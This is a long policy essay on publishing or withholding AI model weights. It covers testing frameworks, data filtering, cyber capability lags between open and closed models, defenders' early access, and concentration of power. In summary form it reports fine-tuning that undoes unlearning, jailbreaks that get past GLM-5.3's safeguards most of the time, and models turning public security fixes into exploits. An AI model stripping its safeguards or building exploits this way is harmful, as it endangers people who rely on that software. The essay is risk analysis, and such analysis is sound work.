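The case also depends on who else is releasing model weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if American developers gave up on open models, Chinese ones with weaker safeguards would spread everywhere. He wants American laboratories to find ways to remove dangerous capabilities and build guardrails that users cannot easily strip out, then spread those methods by releasing models and sharing them with China. He suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards.

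This would mostly protect honest users. A hospital might switch to the safer American model, but a criminal could still download whichever model had the weakest guardrails. Hedlin's diplomatic argument does not have that problem. He expects the two governments to agree on common standards more easily if both have advanced open models to regulate, because each would then give up something comparable.

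### Safety and cheaper AI

Much of the July letter is about prosperity. The signatories say that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. According to Mozilla, the best open model on 1 September 2026 scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash, which signed the letter, plans to move routine analysis to Chinese open models because they cost much less, and to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider.

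Cheaper analysis of delivery data is a benefit but makes nobody safer, so it belongs in $F$, the forgone benefits, in the formula for the net effect of withholding. The claims about hidden failures and weaker defences belong in $C$, the countervailing risks. Competition belongs in both, because a hospital that can change suppliers pays less and can keep working when one of them fails. But evidence that hospitals save money does not show that outages do less harm.

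The distinction matters most when the danger is extreme. Lower prices could justify a somewhat higher risk of fraud, but hardly anyone would accept a noticeably higher risk of a pandemic to get them. Anyone who argues for releasing a model that might carry such a risk needs to show that withholding it would create dangers on a similar scale.

### Who gains

None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Nvidia sells chips for running AI, and open models bring it customers among regional cloud companies and firms with their own data centres, which, unlike Google and Amazon, don't design their own AI chips. Replit, another signatory, builds its coding service on other companies' models and wants cheaper ones. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*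 (Forlini, 2026), its president says Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

Companies that sell closed models have, in theory, the opposite interest. The Next Web expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to gain most from a crackdown on Chinese competitors, and none of the three signed at first. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* explains that widespread open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce profits, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

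But Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei also opposes a ban. Forlini suspects OpenAI feared that the government would decide which models companies may offer. In June, the Trump administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, because the letter left it free to keep its best models private.

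The number of signatures is weak evidence about safety, since many of those 270 companies and organisations had good commercial reasons to sign even if open models made the world no safer. These interests do not make the safety argument wrong, just as OpenAI's revenue from closed models does not refute its warnings about open ones.

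## The case for deciding model by model

Some people think that neither always publishing weights nor always withholding them is safe. They want each highly capable model to be tested and the results to determine how widely it is shared. Most models would still be released openly, but a few might never be. The hard part is deciding what to measure and how bad a result must be to stop a release.

### Amodei's proposal

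On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter in defence of open weights, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a response. His company had become the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

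Amodei thought that barring American companies from using Chinese open models would shield companies like his from competition without making anyone safer, since the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would also do nothing about his greater fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. A model that a government trains in secret for its army is dangerous whether or not anyone publishes the weights. To prevent such a government from getting ahead, he wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

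To address the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks, he proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He accepts that open models may carry more risk, but wants tests to establish whether they do and whether developers can reduce that risk.

Amodei also doubts the letter's claims that open models help defenders more than attackers and make safeguards easier to build. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, showed that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

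Amodei wants rigorous testing to settle such questions, but testing a model can answer them only in part. Tests can show that a model finds a way into a hospital's computers, but not how many hospitals would repair the flaw within a week or how quickly factories could make a vaccine. He also does not say what result should stop a release.

### What to measure and when to restrict

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, give a fuller scheme in *Beyond the Binary*. They begin with an inconsistency between two models in 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and around the same time DeepSeek published an open model that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so the DeepSeek model was not necessarily more dangerous, but the industry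 had no common standard for comparing the two.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to work with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, measure what models can do in specific threat scenarios, and set thresholds. Most models would probably stay open. If a leading model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other people could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

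The scheme leaves the thresholds to the institutes, and its example from biology suggests they will be hard to set. Expert reports from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation both concluded that AI could not yet automate the creation of a biological threat. The National Academies report dealt mainly with specialised design tools and found little immediate danger. The RAND report looked at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level. An institute relying on the National Academies report might only monitor new models, while one relying on the RAND report might start restricting them.

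Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, a developer would assess four things:

- where people will use the model, and under what oversight
- who could misuse it, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with as many resources as the developer
- what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights after fine-tuning them
- how well society could withstand the harm, which depends on such things as network security and whether DNA suppliers screen orders

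A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once defences have improved. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Risk is acceptable even if users strip out the safeguards | Publishes the weights and watches for problems |
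| **Yellow** | Risk is tolerable only with extra protection | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted users or a hosted service |
| **Red** | The model crosses a red line, for instance on biological threats | Suspends or postpones release |

The developer tests again after any major change to the model, its tools or the way it will be released. Models well below the frontier need only lighter checks.

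Developers assign zones by overall judgement, with no numerical cut-off, so two developers with identical test results could choose different zones, and one that profits from publishing has a reason to choose green. None of the four assessments measures the harm of withholding a model. Under the framework, developers should weigh the benefits of openness and count the help that open models give defenders as part of society's resilience. But a yellow rating would not change to green even if it left every hospital dependent on one closed provider.

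### Options between publishing and withholding

An intermediate option is risk-superior to withholding if it reduces both misuse and countervailing risk. In the invented figures used earlier, misuse does 100 units of harm if a developer publishes its weights and 80 if it withholds them, but withholding adds 9 units of countervailing risk. If giving vetted defenders access cut misuse to 78 units and countervailing risk to 7, it would be risk-superior. Publishing a model trained on filtered data might instead lead to 84 units of misuse and 3 of countervailing risk. Its total of 87 would be slightly lower than the 89 for withholding, but it would be a compromise because misuse would be higher.

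A developer can delay publication to give defenders time. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American start-up Thinking Machines, proposes widening access step by step, each time choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". Defenders might get a hosted version first, followed by monitored access for the public and then release of the weights. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos.

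Delaying release makes it less likely that defenders will be unprepared, and users stop depending on the developer if the weights are eventually released. Delay helps much less against a threat such as a pandemic, because a few months is too little time to prepare. If developers hold back every new model for six months, the public stays six months behind, and those with early access keep their advantage. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify each step or what should halt the process. Without such rules, a delay could easily become permanent.

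Vetted access can continue indefinitely. It mainly reduces two countervailing risks, weaker defences and weaker outside scrutiny. If the developer also lets vetted users fine-tune the model on its servers, defenders can adapt it to their own work while the developer monitors them. The team that won an American government contest in automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. But the developer still decides who counts as a defender and can end their access, so defenders remain dependent on the developer and power remains concentrated.

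Letting vetted users download the weights would make them more independent, but a single leak would effectively publish the model. Stephen Casper and colleagues discuss a partial remedy in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which is to keep some of the model's layers on the developer's servers. In the small models that researchers have studied, attackers could easily reconstruct the missing layers if only a small part was withheld. Sending data between the two parts also slows the model down.

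### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data and publish the resulting model. Filtering is harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to make a finished model forget what it has learned. Attackers have reversed leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Amodei's post mentions a promising variation by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject, so a developer could publish a reduced model and keep the complete one for trusted users. One training run produced five versions that would otherwise have required five runs. In models of up to five billion parameters, the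 method worked about as well as filtering, and removal became more effective as the models grew.

The largest AI models are much bigger than that, and the test attack was mild. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens (words or parts of words) from each removed subject, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the ability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made recovery harder by adding training steps to worsen the model's predictions of unwanted text, in this case medical papers. To match an unfiltered model of one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

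These multiples can make filtering seem safer than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone pastes into a prompt or lets it look up. Biology models have a similar weakness. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on the missing genomes can restore or improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities.

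Filtering also works only if developers can find the dangerous material. When Roland and colleagues labelled half of the training data, the filtered models did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85 percent of its training. Models with removable modules did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent.

A filtered open model reduces dependence, because a hospital can run its own copy for most tasks. But the hazardous knowledge stays with whoever holds the complete model, so an honest virologist still has to ask for access. The tradeoff is harder in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also creates a new countervailing risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people can use the same techniques to suppress historical facts or political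 viewpoints.

### Publishing a smaller model

Some developers publish a weaker model and keep their best one private, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and GPT-5. Many customers don't need the best model: a small open one can handle a clinic's routine paperwork, and Hedlin notes that some models fit on a personal device. Releasing the weaker model makes customers less dependent on the developer for everyday work, but it does little to reduce the power concentrated in the companies with the best models. Outsiders who study the small model may also miss flaws that appear only in the large one.

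A small model isn't necessarily safe. Özcan and colleagues treat size as only a rough guide to capability, and low running costs also make a model less expensive to misuse. Thinking Machines therefore tested both sizes of its open model, Inkling, although neither was at the frontier. It brought in four outside organisations and also fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, because people could already download models that were at least as capable in the dangerous subjects. The decision will be harder if the company's next models are stronger. It was already training more powerful ones when Inkling came out, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

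### What tests can miss

People who favour withholding doubt that passing a test proves much. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harmful use before release. Thinking Machines has since done the same. But attackers can use methods other than fine-tuning, such as merging two models or editing the weights directly. A little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can also raise a model's performance well above what was advertised. And someone may find a better technique after the weights are public.

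Supporters of open release can make the reverse complaint. If regulators treat a high score on virology questions as proof of danger, they may hold back useful models without making anyone safer. More realistic tests would help with both problems, but they cost more and take longer.

### Who pays for the tests

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks Amodei's approach would protect Anthropic, and accuses the company of using fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks expects long queues for approval and considers AI "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answers that Anthropic has favoured rules that exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or that cover only the most capable models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls this the right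 structure in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*.

Anthropic has also backed rules that would bind it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and fine companies that fail to comply. Anthropic endorsed that version, while OpenAI endorsed a milder one. This is some evidence against Sacks's charge, though a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one.

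The exemptions help small developers only until their models cross the capability threshold, after which they would face the same tests as Anthropic with far less money. The framework's advice to set lower thresholds for open models would also favour incumbents, because a closed company could sell a capability that an open competitor may not publish. The difference is justified on safety grounds, but it would still push customers towards closed providers. An assessment of the testing rules has to count that as a countervailing risk.

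### Models that nobody submits

The American government began with voluntary tests. In June 2026, Trump signed an order allowing officials access to certain models in the 30 days before release. The plan the White House showed companies in August covered only closed American models with leading cyber capabilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to add powerful open models. By September the White House still had not published the plan, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders could not judge the tests.

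That month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A law would cover American companies that decline to volunteer, but most of the capable open models are Chinese. If the rules made only American developers hold back models that failed, criminals could download a Chinese one instead. The rules would then prevent little misuse and leave American users with fewer domestic open models. They would also do little against an attacker able to train or steal a model, as Mishcon de Reya points out.

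Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing them. Z.AI helped write the framework, which suggests that at least one major Chinese developer accepts the principle of withholding a dangerous model. Agreement on cyber capabilities looks harder because governments want to use those themselves.

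## How much misuse withholding prevents

A criminal who cannot get one AI model can often use another that is nearly as good, or do the job with older tools. Withholding a model's weights therefore prevents only the misuse that would not have happened without them, which is $T$ in the formula for the net effect. The best evidence on the size of $T$ comes from cyberattacks. Evaluators have measured how quickly open models catch up with closed ones at hacking, and in August 2026 a Chinese company published a model that hacks almost as well as the one Anthropic had withheld in April.

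### How far open models trail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It draws on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking software apart to see how it works. AISI rated 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 8 as work for a security specialist with more than ten years' experience, and the rest as in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

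The other kind used simulated networks. One imitates a company with about 20 machines, and the attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attacked it ten times.

On the narrow tasks of every difficulty, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months. On the company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

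The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about \$85 with Opus 4.5 or its successor Opus 4.6, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help if the model fails by chance, but much less if it isn't capable of the next step.

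Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and setting off alarms did not count against the models, so the results are little evidence of how the models would do against a well-guarded company. AISI also had fewer networks than narrow tasks and is less confident in the network comparison. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try hard to get the best performance out of them.

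A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, was far better. CAISI used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. AISI said it could not predict from its own results whether open models would repeat that jump. Kimi K3 closed part of the gap, scoring 32 percent when CAISI tested it, and GLM-5.3 soon closed most of the rest.

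Two later estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a Donweb blog post reviewing the evidence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index compiled by Epoch AI and found a longer lag.

| Measured by | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
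| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Blanco | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Barry's figure would fit within AISI's range for 2025, so it is not certain that the gap has been shrinking. All of the 2026 estimates are well under a year.

### What the delay is worth

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has similar ones. A hypothetical example shows why the preparation matters more than the delay. Suppose a new model lets criminals carry out ten extra attacks a month until defenders fix the flaws it can find, and the fixes take twelve months once defenders have the model too.

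- If the developer publishes the weights immediately, both sides start together and criminals carry out 120 attacks.
- If it shares the model with nobody, and an equally good open model appears four months later, criminals still carry out 120 attacks, only later.
- If it gives defenders the model during those four months, they have eight months of repairs left when criminals get theirs, and the total falls to 80.

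Anthropic chose the third course with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure counts discoveries, and a flaw remains useful to an attacker until somebody writes a repair and the people who run the software install it. If half of the early repairs in the example had not reached users when the open model appeared, the defenders would be only two months ahead and would prevent 20 attacks instead of 40.

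In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, written in April, Chmura (2026) expected known but unpatched flaws to be the weak point and predicted more attacks on them.

Security fixes can even help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiment, which used a malicious website to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's fixes appeared in the public code before users received them. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws and attack the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about \$1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

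A programme that produces thousands of repairs can therefore give attackers thousands of clues about the flaws they fix. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep repairs private until they can ship them, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but even that may be too slow.

The experiment was harder than readers might infer from the \$1,000. Epoch spent more than \$100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about as much on them. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed, and make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

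How much early access helps defenders may depend on how quickly repairs are installed. Defenders can remove a flaw in a self-updating browser from nearly every computer within weeks, so a few months of early access can do lasting good. The operator of an old water plant may never install the repair, in which case finding the flaw early achieves nothing and publishing it may do harm. Early access also helps only the defenders who get it. Z.AI made this argument for its own release, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield".

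### The release of GLM-5.3

In mid-August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights.

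A two-week delay is long enough to repair some flaws, but Glasswing's defenders had already had four months. The delay could not do much to improve the safeguards either. Z.AI described systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks, but only the training goes with the weights when someone downloads them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model, and then published it under the permissive MIT licence.

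On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber work so far. Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. Its main result, according to Blanco, was that in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete working exploits and Mythos Preview built 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2, which is two months older than GLM-5.3, never did.

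Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These tests measured whether the model would cooperate. As Blanco points out, they ran no code, so they don't show how often a real attack would have worked. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, and added that defenders could benefit too.

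Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had a stake in showing that its own caution was justified, so outside tests matter here. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). GLM-5.3 seems to be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by autumn Mythos Preview was no longer at the frontier.

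Nathan Lambert replied to the warnings on 6 October, when nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He argued that people who feared open models had in effect made a "falsifiable prediction", and that it looked set to fail. He thought that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk.

The lack of a visible disaster counts against the most alarming forecasts. It is weaker evidence for Lambert's claim about April, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview found. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, criminals would have had the model before those flaws were fixed. If Glasswing worked, one would expect no visible disaster in September. Investigators also often can't tell which model an attacker used, so some attacks may not have been traced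 to a model.

The flaws that made Lambert less sure in late October included some in PHP software and GitLab. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. It is hard to tell how much the month's news shows about AI misuse, because cryptocurrency firms suffered large thefts long before AI, as he notes, and a surge of disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first.

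### What attackers could do anyway

Some of the misuse that people attribute to advanced models would happen without them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and the security firm Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. If criminals have equally good methods, withholding Mythos prevents less misuse. These alternatives also mean that Glasswing gave defenders less that they couldn't have got elsewhere.

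Blanco reports that, in Lambert's reading of the public record, most documented attacks involving AI used closed models. This is partly because the developers of closed models watch for abuse and publish what they find, which nobody can do for a model running on a criminal's own machine. The record therefore probably understates the share of attacks that use open models, but it does show that a good deal of misuse continues when weights are kept private.

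*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Saxe) argues that privacy matters more to criminals than having the best model. Few of them are limited by a single difficult task, such as finding a new flaw. They would gain more from a team of AI agents that could break into a network, stay there and spread, with a person checking in occasionally. A criminal who rents a closed model for this risks losing the account partway through. On this view, publishing even a second-rate model adds some misuse, which a comparison with the best closed model would not show.

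Evidence of such attacks is beginning to appear. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The finding came before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3.

### One developer or all of them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 before the end of August. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept this level of hacking ability out of general reach for less than five months. For that decision, $T$ is the misuse that would have occurred in those months, plus any later attacks that Glasswing's repairs prevent.

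The same decision would prevent much less misuse today, because criminals already have GLM-5.3. Keeping a model private would prevent hardly any cyberattacks if it were no better at hacking than that. Withholding a model that is well ahead of the open ones still delays misuse, and each big advance at the frontier starts a new delay, though it could be short. In late October, Ament and colleagues expected the weights of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released within days, and thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at hacking.

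If every developer withheld, the delay could last for years. In the invented example, a full year without an equivalent open model would let the defenders finish their repairs and prevent all 120 attacks, provided that nobody stole the weights and everyone whose software needed repair had access to the withheld model. But a rule for American developers alone would not have stopped GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

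Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models, and infers that it has not yet found the risk unacceptable. Open models win these companies users, investors and talent. The companies are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many customers while training the next model. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats to China's own interests will change the government's mind. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and for keeping it secure and controllable.

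A column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. The battle may well be unwinnable in the long run, but that is a weak objection to a delay of a few months, which can make those systems easier to secure if defenders use the time.

### Why biology is different

None of these measurements can be assumed to hold for biological weapons. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct or would help anyone in a laboratory.

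A delay also gives defenders time to prepare, which helps more when defenses can be built quickly. A software company can write a repair in days and send it to millions of computers. Protecting people against a new pathogen means developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it, which Amodei thinks would take years even in the best case. With four months of early access, defenders would complete a third of the work in the software example, but only a fifteenth of the work on a vaccine if it takes five years. Researchers could improve some defenses sooner, such as the screening of DNA orders, but most of the danger would remain when the open model arrived.

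Withholding a model with dangerous biological abilities would therefore help mainly by reducing the time anyone could use it. Suppose public access to such a model raised the chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.1 percentage points a year (again, an invented figure). A five-month delay by one developer would lower the chance by about 0.04 points, while a ten-year delay by all developers would lower it by about 1 point and give vaccine makers time to prepare. Given how many people a pandemic could kill, even the smaller reduction might justify considerable inconvenience. But most of the benefit depends on other developers holding back too.

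## Whether withholding concentrates power

The head start that withholding weights can give defenders also gives the developer power. The company could use that power to overcharge its customers. Its leaders, or a faction inside a government, could use it to take over a state, and a government could use it against its own citizens or other countries. Publishing weights does most to limit a company's power over its customers. It is less likely to stop a seizure of power, and it can help a repressive government.

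### Power over customers

What a provider can charge depends on what its customers could use instead. Suppose an open model can do a job for a hospital at a cost of $p$, and a closed model does it better by an amount worth $v$ to the hospital. The most that the hospital will pay for the closed model is

$$p_{\max} = p + v$$

In a hypothetical case, a hospital can do a job with an open model for \$6, and a closed model's better result is worth \$2 more to it. The closed model's provider can then charge up to \$8. If no other model can do the job, and the job is worth \$50 to the hospital, the provider can charge almost \$50. A second closed model would also hold the price down, so open models matter most when few companies sell the most capable models.

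Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect the number of competitors to shrink. They say frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, because a model is very expensive to develop but cheap to offer to each additional customer. When they wrote, the cost of developing a frontier model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by about two-thirds a year. If both trends continued and chip prices stayed the same, matching a \$1 billion model two years later would cost about \$110 million, but developing a new frontier model would cost more than \$6 billion. Open weights would save a newcomer the \$110 million, but it would still need more than \$6 billion to compete at the frontier.

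The evidence on competition is mixed. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult benchmark. But Davidson and colleagues also cite a count showing that the number of groups behind the most expensive models rose from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. Neither figure measures market share.

Mozilla's price comparison shows that customers have a cheaper alternative to the best closed model, but not that closed providers lowered their prices in response. Establishing that would require closed providers' prices and market shares before and after a release such as Kimi K3, and a way to separate the release's effect from competition among closed providers and the falling cost of running any model. There is no good public evidence of this kind for 2025 and 2026, so the claim that open releases weaken dominant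 providers rests mainly on economic theory, though the theory is plausible for routine work.

A large company can also publish weights to weaken its rivals. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains that a software firm may give away its program because it sells consulting and technical support to the people who use it. A cloud company can give away a model for a similar reason, since customers need computers to run it. A start-up whose only product is a model cannot compete with a free one for long. If it goes out of business, the cloud company has one fewer competitor and can keep its next model private. Customers still have the old weights, which limit what the company can charge for the old abilities but not for new ones.

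### Who owns the computers

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West develop a broader version of this objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They accept that open models have real advantages, since outsiders can inspect them to some extent, reuse them and build on them. But they conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, because a few large companies control much of what a company needs besides a model: computing power, data, workers to label the data and correct the model's answers, software for building models, and a way to reach customers.

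Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two widely used toolkits for building AI. When outsiders use these tools, their work fits easily into the companies' own systems. Widder and colleagues compare this to the way large technology firms absorbed many open-source software projects. They also object that companies call very different products "open", and that some use the word to argue against regulation, which can leave those companies more powerful.

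This argument is strongest for the power to build new models. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of one training run, but not the chips or data needed for the next. The argument is weaker for customers who only want to use an existing model. A hospital with the weights may have to rent computers from a large cloud company, but it can move the model to another host if the price goes up, which it could not do if only one company had the model. Some power passes from the developer to the cloud companies, and how much the hospital gains depends on how many of those companies compete for its business.

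The progress of Chinese open models since 2024 also suggests that computing power is less decisive than Widder and colleagues implied. Chinese developers are short of chips, yet within five months Z.AI nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. But Widder and colleagues' conclusion is about openness "alone", and an open model could still reduce a company's power without ending its dominance.

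Bostrom argued in 2017 that if every developer has the same algorithms, the differences between them will come mainly from computing power and data. He thought this might reassure people who would rather leave advanced AI to existing governments, elites and the public than to whichever laboratory made a lucky breakthrough. Computing power is fairly widely distributed, and governments can control it to some degree. But openness could help a small group if progress depended on one last idea, because the group could add that idea to everyone else's published work. If developers kept their work secret, each would have to make all the discoveries itself, which would favour large teams.

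He was writing about sharing code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and publishing weights shares less than that. People can study the finished model and train it further, but they may not learn how to make a better one. The benefits and dangers he expected from a closer race are therefore probably smaller when a developer publishes only the weights.

### Taking over a state

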